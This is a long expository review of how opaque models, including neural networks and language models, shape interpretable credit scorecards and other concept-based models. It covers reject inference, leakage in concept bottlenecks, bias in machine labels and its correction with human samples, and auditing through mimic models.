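*High-dimensional Imputation for the Social Sciences* (2022) points out that leaving out interactions also causes a mismatch. In the example with A and B, suppose A is missing in 40% of cases and the imputer uses B and the outcome, but not their combination. Each filled-in value is then a coin toss, so half are wrong, and the rule "exactly one of A and B" appears to fit 80% of cases instead of all of them.

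The standard advice is to make the imputation model richer than the analysis model. According to *Multiple Imputation* (2018), a review, this usually keeps the intervals valid if the analyst uses the data efficiently, while a poorer imputation model offers no such guarantee. Some mismatch between the models is normal when different people impute and analyze the data, and it isn't always harmful. For example, if the imputer uses a correct assumption that the analyst doesn't, the estimate can be more precise than one from complete data.

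By this standard, a neural network could be a good imputer, since it can use every column and any interaction between them. But nobody can tell from the network which relations it kept. Its extra inputs can also influence the scorecard through the values it fills in. If the invented lender's network estimates income partly from postcode, it may fill in €24,000 for one applicant and €31,000 for another who differs only in postcode. The scorecard will then treat them differently even though it has no line for postcode.

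### Imputation and fairness between groups

Filled-in values can be less accurate for one group than for another. *Fairness without Imputation* (2021) analyses the simple case where values go missing purely by chance and are replaced with the overall average. The difference in error between two groups then depends on how much the groups differ in how often values are missing, in their averages and in how much their values vary. If the averages are far apart, the paper suggests using each group's own average, where that is legal and ethical.

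That advice can backfire when values are missing for a reason. Suppose doctors test minority patients only when they are seriously ill. The tested minority patients average 9.0 on some measure, while the untested ones would average 6.0. In the majority, tested patients average 6.5 and untested ones would average 6.0. If the minority makes up a tenth of the tested patients, the overall average is 6.75. Filling gaps with that average makes the filled-in values 0.75 too high for both groups. Using each group's own average makes them 0.5 too high for the majority and 3.0 too high for the minority. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022) proves that this kind of reversal occurs under a substantial set of missingness patterns, and that the observed data alone can't determine which strategy is fairer.

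*Fairness without Imputation* also proves that no imputation method is fair for every later task. It proposes a decision tree that predicts directly from incomplete records, without a separate imputation model.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders have long faced a larger gap in their data because they never see how refused applicants would have repaid. Reject inference fills this gap with estimates. In the most direct version, called extrapolation, the lender trains a model on accepted borrowers, uses it to label refused applicants as good or bad, and fits a new scorecard to both groups. Another version, re-weighting, counts accepted borrowers more heavily if they resemble refused applicants.

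Hand and Henley questioned the whole practice in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993). Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, set out the argument with a formula. For applicants with the same recorded facts x,

P(default | x) = P(default | accepted, x) × P(accepted | x) + P(default | refused, x) × P(refused | x)

The lender knows every term except the default rate of refused applicants. If acceptance depended only on x and chance, refused applicants would default at the same rate as accepted ones with the same x, and the lender could estimate that rate from accepted borrowers without reject inference. If acceptance also depended on something else that predicts default, the two rates differ, and the lender can't tell by how much from the refused applicants' forms.

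Suppose 100 applicants each have one missed payment on record. A loan officer interviews them and accepts 60, of whom 5% default. Of the 40 refused, 20% would have defaulted, so the true default rate for the whole group is 11%. A network trained on the accepted borrowers estimates 5% for everyone, and a scorecard trained on the network's estimates also gives 5%, but that figure now appears to be based on 100 cases instead of 60.

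Hand and Henley concluded that information about who was refused credit can't help without additional assumptions. Those assumptions are hard to check. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) notes that when refusals depended on unrecorded factors, the inference relies entirely on expert judgement and nobody can test whether the model is appropriate.

*Lean Models and Reject Inference* (Banasik and Crook, 2003) replies with a practical argument for using reject inference as insurance, since a lender can't easily tell whether one model fits accepted and refused applicants equally well. On this view, reject inference may reduce the bias and is at worst useless.

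### Tests with the missing outcomes

Crook and Banasik could test the methods because a British lender had accepted almost everyone who applied during part of 1997. They ranked 9,668 English and Welsh applicants with a separate model, treated those below a cut-off as if the lender had refused them, and built scorecards without using their outcomes. The table shows how many of all the applicants, including those treated as refused, each scorecard classified correctly.

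| Scorecard built from | Top 20% accepted | Top 80% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 70.2% | 72.5% |
| Accepted applicants, re-weighted | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Accepted applicants plus extrapolated labels | 69.8% | 72.6% |
| All applicants, with true outcomes | 73.7% | 73.7% |

Neither method made much difference, and re-weighting could do harm. With the top 20% accepted, it lowered the AUC from 0.782 to 0.737. Most of the gap came from not knowing how many bad payers there were among all applicants. With the cut-off set using that figure, the scorecard built from the top 20% got 72.6% right. The labelling model was an ordinary logistic regression, so its failure had nothing to do with opacity, and a neural network would also have lacked the rejected applicants' outcomes.

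In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) found a larger benefit with a newer method. They used data from Monedo, an online lender that normally accepted 20% to 40% of applicants but had also approved some loans at random, which allowed a fair test. Ignoring refused applicants gave an AUC of 0.798, labelling them all as bad gave 0.668, and extrapolation and re-weighting both gave about 0.80. Their own method, which labels only selected refused applicants, reached 0.817 and lowered the rate of bad loans among applicants the model would accept from 23.9% to 22.1%. Most of the improvement came from filtering which refused applicants to include. They still describe the potential of reject inference as modest.

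Other researchers are divided on reject inference. Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021), in *Reject inference methods in credit scoring*, found no method that was consistently best. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that some experts attribute any gains to pure chance, while others consider reject inference good practice.

The same experiments show that testing on accepted borrowers is misleading. Crook and Banasik's scorecard for the top 20% had an AUC of 0.865 on accepted applicants and 0.782 on all applicants. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, the test on accepted borrowers predicted that 1.4% of new loans would go bad, but 21% did. They propose adding refused applicants to the test set and repeatedly drawing their labels at random according to an existing model's scores. On Monedo's data, this reduced the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123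 to 0.011. But if an opaque model supplies the scores, it also influences the test, so the result isn't independent evidence for the new scorecard.

### Why good scoring destroys the evidence

Some methods try to estimate from the data how much the lender's unrecorded information mattered. They need a "shadow variable", a fact that predicts repayment but played no direct part in the decision. Any remaining link between that fact and acceptance must then come from what the lender knew about the applicant's chances of repaying.

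*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, November 2026) re-examines a 2013 study that Bücker co-wrote about a German bank. The bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted had defaulted. Without assumptions about the rejected applicants, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7% to 61%. The original study used months at the current address as its shadow variable because it had no detectable effect on acceptance. A shadow variable also needs to predict repayment, but this one hardly did, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a conventional minimum of 10. The original study's estimate implied that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for a good payer than for a bad one with the same recorded facts. Bücker's rough 95% range for that figure runs from 1.6 to about 630,000.

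None of the bank's 13 recorded facts would have worked better, and Bücker found no usable shadow variable in data on 1.8 million applications to the American lender Lending Club either. Bücker proves that this follows from good scoring. A score designed to predict default will use any fact that improves the prediction, and if the lender accepts people by that score, none of those facts can be a shadow variable. The exception is a fact that predicts default only in a way the score can't represent, such as a curved effect that a linear scorecard misses.

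The problem also affects the points on a readable scorecard. Nine of the coefficients in the bank's scorecard for existing customers were statistically significant among accepted borrowers, so they would look reliable to a reader of the card. Bücker tested the case where good payers had been up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad payers with the same recorded facts. Only one coefficient, for the worst class of credit bureau rating, stayed clearly positive or negative at the 95% level.

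Repeated retraining can make a model's errors worse. If the first model wrongly refuses all self-employed applicants, later data contain no self-employed borrowers who could reveal the mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can end arbitrarily far from the right model, even if the decisions don't change how anyone behaves.

### Where new information can come from

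An opaque labelling model can add information if it uses facts that the scorecard doesn't. SentiLink, a company that sells fraud checks, makes this point in a blog post and notes that legal and policy limits on inputs may be looser for the labelling model than for the final credit model. An excluded fact, such as postcode, can also reach the scorecard this way, through a proxy.

Hand and Henley's review also covered supplementary information, such as how refused applicants repaid other lenders. Such information may not help. In the Monedo test, labels based on credit bureau scores did no better than ignoring refused applicants. The most direct way to learn how refused applicants would repay is to lend to some of them. If 20% would default, measuring that rate to within about four percentage points takes roughly 400 loans, of which about 80 would default.

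## Is a model still interpretable when a machine made its features?

Suppose the invented lender asks applicants to explain their finances in a letter, and adopts a one-line rule to refuse anyone whose letter is aggressive and whose income is low. Thousands of letters arrive, so a language model decides which ones are aggressive. Anyone can still read the rule and apply it to the finished table, even though nobody can read the procedure the model used to fill in the "aggressive" column. The lender could check an estimated income against a payslip, but it could check a label of "aggressive" only against other people's judgement of the same letter.

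### Predicting through named concepts

Most research on models of this kind concerns images. Koh and colleagues defined the standard design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A neural network g turns an input x, such as an x-ray, into scores for named concepts, such as "bone spurs". A second model f turns those scores into a prediction, such as the severity of arthritis. The prediction is f(g(x)), so f receives no information about the x-ray except the scores. Developers often make f a weighted sum, so a person can see how much each concept contributes to the prediction. A doctor who notices that the network missed a bone spur can correct that score and get a new prediction. Researchers call this correction an intervention.

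Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, compare three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts that experts marked on each image, and f learns from the experts' marks.
- **Sequential:** g learns in the same way, but f then learns from g's scores instead of the experts' marks.
- **Joint:** g and f learn together, and training minimises a weighted total of the errors on the concepts and the errors on the final prediction.

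### What the names leave out

A concept score can carry information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call leakage. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez) illustrates this with an animal classifier that has the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the two concepts can't distinguish them. But suppose the network scores cats 0.95 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and dogs 0.90 for fur and 0.95 for tail. All four scores mean "yes", but whichever concept scores higher identifies the animal. A person reading f would find a large positive weight on fur for cats and might conclude that cats are furrier than dogs.

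Margeloiu and colleagues looked for leakage using 36,369 x-rays that experts had marked for ten concepts. They trained models with only one concept each and compared each model with one that used the experts' true value for that concept. The table shows the typical error in the predicted severity grade for two of the ten concepts and for all ten together.

| Model | Concept 1 only | Concept 10 only | All ten concepts |
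|---|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The true value of concept 10 predicts severity less well than that of almost any other concept. Yet the jointly trained model did better with concept 10 alone than with any other single concept, and almost as well as with all ten. It was passing nearly everything it had learned about severity through the number labeled concept 10.

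Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that the other two training methods avoid this, because they don't reward g for learning about severity. But the sequential model beat the true concept value for nine of the ten concepts, though mostly by small margins. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues explain how this can happen. They trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. The correct answer was always "no", so the concepts couldn't help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network used the first network's two scores to tell them apart with 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The "is a 4" score reflects how far a digit lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it shows roughly what the digit looks like, even when the answer is a clear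 "no". A scorecard is less flexible than the second network and might have extracted less information from the scores.

Another of their experiments shows how much can leak. Each case had three independent yes-or-no facts, and the outcome was "yes" if at least two were true. A model given only two of the facts can predict the outcome with certainty when they agree, but no better than chance when they differ. They differ in half of the positive cases and half of the negative ones, so this is true of both cases in a quarter of random positive-negative pairs. The model ranks half of those pairs wrongly, which makes the best possible AUC 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. A jointly trained model with only those two concepts reached 0.999, so its two scores must also have carried the third fact.

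The lender's rule could leak in the same way if it used a score instead of a yes or no. Suppose polite letters score 0.02 for aggression when written in fluent English and 0.06 when written by people still learning English. Both scores mean "not aggressive", but a scorecard that multiplies the score by a large number of points would penalize the second group more.

### Yes-or-no concepts

An obvious remedy is to pass only "yes" or "no" to the second model. Researchers call these concepts hard and probabilities soft, as they do with labels. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues compared the two on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. They also tried a version that predicts the concepts one after another, so that each prediction can use the earlier ones.

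| Model | Got all 112 concepts right | Got the species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, with little weight on concept errors | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The 0.1% figure looks worse than it is, because a model that was right about each concept 94% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 112 right in only 0.1% of photographs. The interventions are better evidence of leakage. When Havasi and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the soft joint models quickly became less accurate, and they still misidentified birds even when every concept was correct. They had been relying on information that the corrections removed. The hard models improved with each correction.

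However, the hard models in this comparison used a small neural network for the final step, while the soft ones used a weighted sum. The hard models' concepts deserved more trust, but nobody could read how the network combined them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, November 30, 2026) keeps the weighted sum. Park's model first estimates which of several typical combinations of concepts a photograph shows. If a user confirms that a bird has a black crown, combinations with a black crown become more likely, and the estimate for a black throat rises too. In the same tests, Park's model with hard concepts identified 72.4% of birds correctly, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary hard model and 67.5% for a soft one.

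Hard concepts, which take only yes-or-no values, can carry less extra information than soft ones, but they can still carry some. Eight yes-or-no answers are enough to give each of 200 species its own code, and the bird models have 112. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless, randomly drawn hard concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the images.

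The experts' labels can also weaken the link between a feature's name and what the network detects. Havasi and colleagues, following Koh and colleagues, gave every bird of a species the same labels by majority vote, so if most ravens in the data have black wings, every raven is labelled as having them. A network can then get "black wings" right by recognising a raven from its beak. This may help explain why Margeloiu and colleagues found that their networks' scores for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and that their scores for leg colour didn't depend on the leg. They warn that the technique they used to locate the relevant pixels may not suit these models.

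### Measuring leakage, and a defence of it

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual design doesn't restrict the information in a concept's score. Training ensures that the score predicts its concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. They add a penalty for any information that the concept doesn't require.

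Checking whether such a penalty works requires a measure of leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses two published measures. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept contains about the outcome than its true value does. Interconcept leakage is how much more information two predicted concepts contain about each other than their true values do. Three of four designs had concept-task leakage between 0.05 and 0.11, and the fourth had 0.002. The fourth scored so low because it predicts the outcome from the image without using its concepts. A leakage score therefore means little unless the developer also shows that the prediction depends on the concepts.

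Leakage is tempting because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes it as a kind of shortcut that models take when the concepts don't contain everything the input reveals about the outcome. Havasi and colleagues propose measuring completeness as

completeness = (information about the outcome in the concepts) / (information about it in the concepts and the input together)

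A value of 1 means the input adds no information beyond the concepts. If the value is below 1, a leak-free model has to give up some accuracy. Havasi and colleagues suggest adding a separate set of unnamed concepts, which the developer can measure and switch off.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) goes further and argues that some leakage is benign. On the bird photographs, a model limited to only 22 concepts identified 47.6% of birds, while a model with 500 additional unnamed features identified 73.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga trained the larger model to predict well even when someone had set all its named concepts to their true values, and it then responded properly to corrections. For each species, the larger model's five largest weights included on average 4.3 of the smaller model's top five, compared with 4.5 shared by two copies of the smaller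 model with different random starts.

This is good evidence that the two models use the named concepts in similar ways. But the larger model was no better at predicting those concepts, so its gain of almost 26 points must come mainly from other information. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. Such a model can't fully explain the bird's species, but it can explain its prediction, because a weighted sum of 22 yes-or-no concepts shows exactly why it gave its answer, even when the answer is wrong. A scorecard with 22 named lines and 500 unnamed ones may predict better, and a lender could defend it on those grounds, but an applicant couldn't use it to work out why they were refused.

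### Concepts that other models propose and score

Expert labels are expensive, so developers increasingly get labels from other models. A language model lists concepts that might help, a vision-language model scores every training image for each concept, and the concept network learns from those scores. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* that this is distillation. The scorecard's points may come from real outcomes, but each of its terms was learned from an opaque model's labels.

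Both steps can introduce errors. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that concept lists written by language models scored 2.3 to 2.9 points below general predefined lists and introduced spurious associations. Debole and colleagues studied scoring separately by giving every model the experts' list and comparing the machine labels with the experts' labels. Precision is the share of the machine's "yes" labels that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. Both are averaged over concepts.

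| Images | LLaVA: precision | LLaVA: recall | Grounding DINO: precision | Grounding DINO: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 92% | 66% | 97% | 90% |
| Celebrities' faces | 69% | 67% | 56% | 54% |
| Computer-drawn shapes | 13% | 13% | 18% | 64% |

The shapes were plain coloured objects that a child could label. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models failed because they had seen few such images in training. Both models are small by late-2026 standards, and newer ones would probably do better. But good results on one type of data didn't predict good results on another, so a lender couldn't rely on a language model's results on product reviews to show that it can judge letters about debt.

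Poor concepts also did little to lower the final accuracy. On the faces, models predicted the celebrity's recorded gender from 39 other attributes. A model trained on experts' labels scored 0.95 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and 0.75 on the quality of its concepts. One trained on machine scores had an F1 of 0.99 and a concept quality of 0.41. The paper calls the quality measure AUC, but some values are as low as 0.17, which on the usual scale would mean ranking images almost backwards. The order of the models is therefore safer to rely on than the values.

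The leakage test in the same paper predicts the outcome from the concepts that should be least relevant to it, then adds the others one by one, and measures how far the predicted concepts outperform the true ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage on the faces was 0.41 for the expert-labelled model and from 0.42 to 0.99 for the machine-labelled ones. On the birds, the expert-labelled model leaked the most, at 0.10. Leakage can therefore occur even with expert labels, and machine labels don't always increase it.

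### When the annotator makes more mistakes about one group

People also use machine labels to draw conclusions about the world, such as whether one group writes more aggressive letters than another. Mahinpei and colleagues warn against this kind of inference. A network's score for "increased tremors" could predict Parkinson's disease even if tremors themselves don't, because the score may carry other information.

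Ordinary labelling errors can mislead too, even if nothing leaks. Suppose 20% of letters are aggressive in both group A and group B, and the lender's language model catches 90% of them in both. It also flags some harmless letters by mistake: 5% of them in group A, and 15% in group B, whose members tend to write more bluntly. The share of letters it flags is

flagged share = (share aggressive × share caught) + (share harmless × false alarm rate)

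This gives 0.18 + 0.04 = 22% for group A and 0.18 + 0.12 = 30% for group B.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive letters | 200 | 200 |
| Aggressive letters flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Harmless letters flagged | 40 | 120 |
| All flagged letters | 220 | 300 |
| Share of flags that are right | 82% | 60% |

The data now show a false gap of eight points between the groups. With 10,000 letters from each group, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so it would pass any significance test. The developer's usual check of overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either. The model labels 94% of group A's letters correctly and 86% of group B's, so with groups of equal size its overall accuracy would be a respectable 90%.

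If half the applicants in each group have low incomes, and income is unrelated to what applicants write, the lender's rule refuses 110 of every 1,000 applicants in group A and 150 in group B. With perfect labels it would refuse 100 in each. The rule itself treats the groups alike, so the difference comes entirely from errors in the opaque model's labels.

A scorecard that used the flag would have a different problem, because the language model's labelling errors would distort the flag's weight. Suppose aggressive letters do predict losses, and the labelling errors are unrelated to anything else that predicts them. A card fitted by least squares to group A would give the flag only 79% of the weight that true labels would get, and one fitted to group B only 57%. A reader might conclude that aggression matters less in group B, when the language model is only worse at recognising it there.

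### Correcting the conclusions with a human sample

The lender can correct such estimates without having people read every letter. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, people label a random sample, and the analyst uses it to measure the machine's average error:

corrected share = machine's share among all letters + average of (human label − machine label) in the sample

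Suppose people read 500 of group B's 10,000 letters. They should find about 60 false alarms and 10 missed letters, so the machine overstates the share by 50/500, or 10 points, and the corrected share is 30% − 10% = 20%. In 500 of group A's letters, they should find about 20 false alarms and 10 misses, so the corrected share is 22% − 2% = 20%. The results will vary from sample to sample, so the corrected gap has a margin of error of about four points, which is small enough to rule out a gap of eight.

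The benefit of adding machine labels depends on their quality. With the 500 human labels alone, the standard error for either group would be 1.8 points. Adding the machine labels lowers it to 1.7 for group B and to 1.2 for group A, a reduction that would otherwise require more than twice as many human labels. A later refinement gives the machine labels less weight where they are less reliable. At roughly half weight, group B's standard error falls to 1.4.

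Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the same idea letter by letter, so that the analyst can use the corrected labels in a regression. Each letter has a known probability π of going to a human reader. A letter that nobody reads keeps its machine label, and one that somebody reads gets

machine label + (human label − machine label) / π

If π is 5%, a harmless letter that the machine flagged gets the label 1 + (0 − 1)/0.05 = −19. That label makes no sense for a single letter, but this letter represents 20 harmless letters that the machine flagged. The other 19 keep the label 1, so the 20 labels add up to zero, the correct number of aggressive letters among them.

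Both methods remain valid however bad the machine is, but only under certain conditions:

- Chance has to decide which letters people read, with probabilities that the analyst knows and that are above zero for every letter. If staff pick letters that look interesting, the correction is biased.
- The sample has to come from the same letters as the conclusion. An error rate measured last year may not hold after the lender changes its form or its language model.
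- The sample has to be large enough in each group the analyst wants to compare.
- The human labels have to be right. If the readers also mistake bluntness for aggression, the corrected figures will repeat their mistake.

When these conditions hold, the human sample independently supports the conclusion, and the lender doesn't need to understand the language model. But the correction applies to averages and coefficients, not to individual applicants. An applicant in group B whose harmless letter was flagged is still refused, even if the lender's report correctly puts both groups at 20%. To fix the decisions, a person would have to read every low-income applicant's flagged letter before the lender refuses them. That means reading 110 letters per 1,000 applicants in group A and 150 in group B. If the readers judge correctly, 90 refusals remain in each group.

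### Trees that a language model writes

A language model can also write the rules themselves. *From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for building a decision tree when only a handful of cases have known outcomes.

1. The language model receives the names and types of the features, but no data. It writes simple tests, such as "glucose below 140", and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10.
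2. An algorithm arranges the tests into a tree of three or four levels. It starts with the tests that have the highest confidence ratings and, among equals, picks the one that best separates the labelled cases.
3. The language model reads the path to each leaf and gives a probability for each outcome. If it gives more than 70% to an outcome other than the leaf's current label, its choice replaces that label.

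The algorithm measures separation by Gini impurity, which for two outcomes is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of cases with one of the outcomes. The paper's worked example has two patients with diabetes and two without, for an impurity of 0.5. Testing whether body mass index is below 30 separates one patient without diabetes from the other three, two of whom have it, and lowers the average impurity to 0.33. One branch of the tree now ends in a leaf based on a single patient and the language model's agreement.

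Qiu and colleagues tested the method on eight data sets, with two labelled cases for each possible outcome and Qwen2.5-72B as the language model.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model's tests, arranged using the labelled cases | 75.3% |
| Linear model on features from a language model (FeatLLM) | 70.1% |
| Logistic regression on the labelled cases | 67.6% |
| Ordinary decision tree on the labelled cases (CART) | 63.7% |
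| Tree written by a language model without any cases | 62.6% |

The combination did better than either the language model or the data alone, but its lead shrank as the number of cases grew. On applications to a nursery school, it was 16 points ahead of the best alternative with six cases, but with 48, logistic regression overtook it by 85.5% to 84.0%. On diabetes, its accuracy was 77.0% with 8, 16 and 32 patients, which suggests that the extra patients hardly changed the tree. Most of the test sets had only 100 cases, so a single accuracy figure near 76% has a margin of error of about eight points.

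Much of what the language model contributes depends on the names of the columns. When Qiu and colleagues had four language models classify cases directly in six newer data sets, replacing the names with numbers lowered accuracy by 20 points on average. They included recent and artificial data to reduce the chance that the models had memorised the records, but note that the comparison can't rule out memorisation. This matters for the older data sets in the main test, such as the diabetes records from 1988, because the test doesn't provide independent support if a language model has already seen the outcomes. Relying on names is also a risk for a lender, because a column with a misleading name could lead to a misleading test.

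These trees avoid the main problem with the lender's rule about letters. "Glucose below 140" has a plain meaning, and a doctor can check it with a blood test and dispute the threshold. But the tree doesn't show whether 140 came from patients or from the language model. Qiu and colleagues warn that their method inherits any biases the language model has, urge caution in high-stakes uses, and leave fairness checks to future work.

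Such a bias could affect which features the tree tests, where it sets the thresholds and what it predicts at the leaves. The leaves are the most exposed, because the language model can overrule the recorded outcomes there. A language model that associates renting and frequent moves with default could label the leaf for renters who recently moved "refuse", even if the only such borrower among the lender's labelled cases repaid in full. Removing the relabelling step would prevent this, but that step raised accuracy in the experiments by 8% on diabetes and 2% on spam. A lender with so few cases can't tell from its own records whether a given change to a leaf corrected a chance pattern in the sample or added a prejudice.

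## Can an auditor detect what the opaque model contributed?

In the postcode example, the lender's scorecard charged renters €40 because the neural network that taught it had overestimated losses in one postcode. The scorecard doesn't show that the charge came from the network. An auditor can learn more from repayment records, access to the network or the training data, but each helps answer a different question.

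### Comparing scores with outcomes

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, developed a method for auditors who can't query an opaque model. The auditor needs only a table of people whom the model has scored, with some of their features and what later happened to them. The method has five steps:

1. Put the scores and the outcomes on the same scale. A risk score used by the Chicago police, for example, hardly tracked actual risk below 350 and then rose with it steeply, so Tan and colleagues first transformed it to make the relationship a straight line.
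2. Fit an additive model to the scores. They call this the mimic model.
3. Fit a second additive model of the same kind to the outcomes, using the same people and features.
4. Subtract the second model from the first, one feature at a time. If the difference for 19-year-olds is positive, the opaque model assigns them more risk than the outcomes justify.
5. Refit both models on many subsets of the data to see how much of each difference could be chance.

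If s is a feature's contribution in the mimic model and o is its contribution in the outcome model, the 95% confidence interval is

(s − o) ± 1.96 × √(Var(s) + Var(o) − 2Cov(s, o))

The covariance term is needed because both models learn from the same people, so an unusual sample can shift both in the same direction. The method depends on additive models because an auditor can subtract one model's age curve from the other's, but has no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another.

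Tan and colleagues tried the method on two scores whose contents they knew. One was a formula for judging whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The mimic model, trained on 126,457 scored stops with 40 features, recovered the coefficients 3, 1 and 1 and assigned zero to every other feature. This was an easy test because an additive model can express the formula exactly.

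The Chicago score, a harder case, estimates a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had published 16 features and said the score used eight of them. The mimic model gave weight only to those eight and none to the rest, which included race and sex. The outcome model gave weight to the unused features too, so they would have helped the prediction.

### What the comparison found in COMPAS

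COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Tan and colleagues had records of fewer than 7,000 people, which the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from a Florida county. The mimic model and the model trained on outcomes agreed on the effects of prior offences and of age between 20 and 70. But the mimic model rated 18- and 19-year-olds as low risk, while the outcomes suggested that their risk was the highest. Compared with the outcomes, it also overestimated the risk of African Americans and women and underestimated that of white people and men.

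These differences have several possible explanations. Only 3% of the people were between 18 and 20, so either model could be wrong about them. COMPAS might also use features missing from ProPublica's records, and Tan and colleagues devised a test for this. If a missing feature influences the score and also predicts reoffending, both models will tend to be wrong about the same people, so their errors will be correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the three other scores the team audited. Every mimic model, including a random forest, had a typical error of at least 2 points on COMPAS's 10-point scale. Adding 3,000 people barely reduced the error, which also suggests the problem was missing features rather than a shortage of data.

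A missing feature can distort the comparison, as the missing postcode distorted the lender's card. If COMPAS used a fact that is more common among African Americans but absent from the records, the mimic model would attribute part of its effect to race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) reach a different conclusion about race in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. They partly reconstructed COMPAS and found that the relationship between its score and age seems to be curved. After they subtracted that curve, the score did not necessarily depend on race. ProPublica's analysis had assumed a straight line for age. Tan and colleagues' model already allows a curve, so this criticism doesn't apply to it directly, but the missing features leave its finding on race uncertain.

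The test for missing features can also fail to reveal inherited errors, because it detects only features that predict the outcome. In the lender's case, the postcode influenced the network's scores but was unrelated to actual losses. A mimic model without the postcode would mispredict the network's scores for people who live there, but the outcome model would not be wrong about their losses. The two models' errors would therefore be uncorrelated, and the test would not detect that the postcode was missing.

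### Locating a teacher's error on a scorecard

Tan and colleagues used their comparison to understand opaque models that organisations were using. An auditor can also adapt it to find what a teacher contributed to a student, although Tan and colleagues did not propose this use. The lender's card is already a mimic model, because the lender fitted it to the network's scores. The auditor fits a second card with the same lines to the same applicants' actual losses, then subtracts it from the first. In the earlier notation, the first card is P(f) + P(b) and the second is P(f), so the difference is P(b), the teacher's error as it appears on the card.

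| Line of the card | Fitted to the network's scores | Fitted to actual losses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | €10 | €0 | €10 |
| Each missed payment | €200 | €200 | €0 |
| Renting | €40 | €0 | €40 |

These figures assume unlimited data. If losses vary by about €500 around their expected values, an estimate of the charge for renting from 1,000 loans has a margin of error of about €62, so the auditor couldn't distinguish a €40 charge from zero. The auditor would need about 4,900 loans for an 80% chance of detecting it.

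The auditor can do better by adding the postcode to both cards, even though the lender's card doesn't use it. The card fitted to the scores then adds €100 for the postcode and nothing for renting, while the card fitted to losses adds nothing for either. With 1,000 loans, the margin of error on the postcode is about €75, so the auditor would usually detect the error and correctly trace it to the postcode. Tan and colleagues include race and sex in their audits for the same reason.

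Adding the postcode works only if the lender has kept the network's scores. An auditor who has only the card and the repayment records can still fit a second card and find differences, but the differences might come from older data or from an employee's manual adjustments. The comparison is also better at finding a teacher's mistakes than its correct contributions. If the network taught the card something true, such as the right penalty for missed payments, the difference is zero.

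### When the outcomes are biased or missing

The comparison assumes that recorded outcomes are accurate. Suppose a collection agency adds €100 in fees to unpaid accounts only in the postcode, raising the average recorded loss there by €100. The card fitted to recorded losses would then charge renters €40 too, and the difference would disappear. Tan and colleagues make the same point about COMPAS, noting that past discrimination against African Americans may have biased the records of who reoffended.

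Lenders also have no outcomes for the people they refused. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that these missing outcomes distort measures of fairness as well as accuracy. One response, used in reject inference, is to fill them in with a model's predictions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how to measure fairness on the completed data.

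This can hide the error that the lender's auditor is looking for. Suppose the lender refused 40% of applicants, and the auditor fills in their losses with the retired network's scores. If refusals are unrelated to the card's inputs, the second card will contain 40% of the network's error. The difference for renting falls from €40 to €24, although the lender's card hasn't changed. If the network supplied all the outcomes, the difference would be zero.

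### Asking the opaque model directly

If the network still runs, the auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. In the example, the two estimates in each pair would differ by €100. The auditor would have more trouble finding a fault without knowing what to test.

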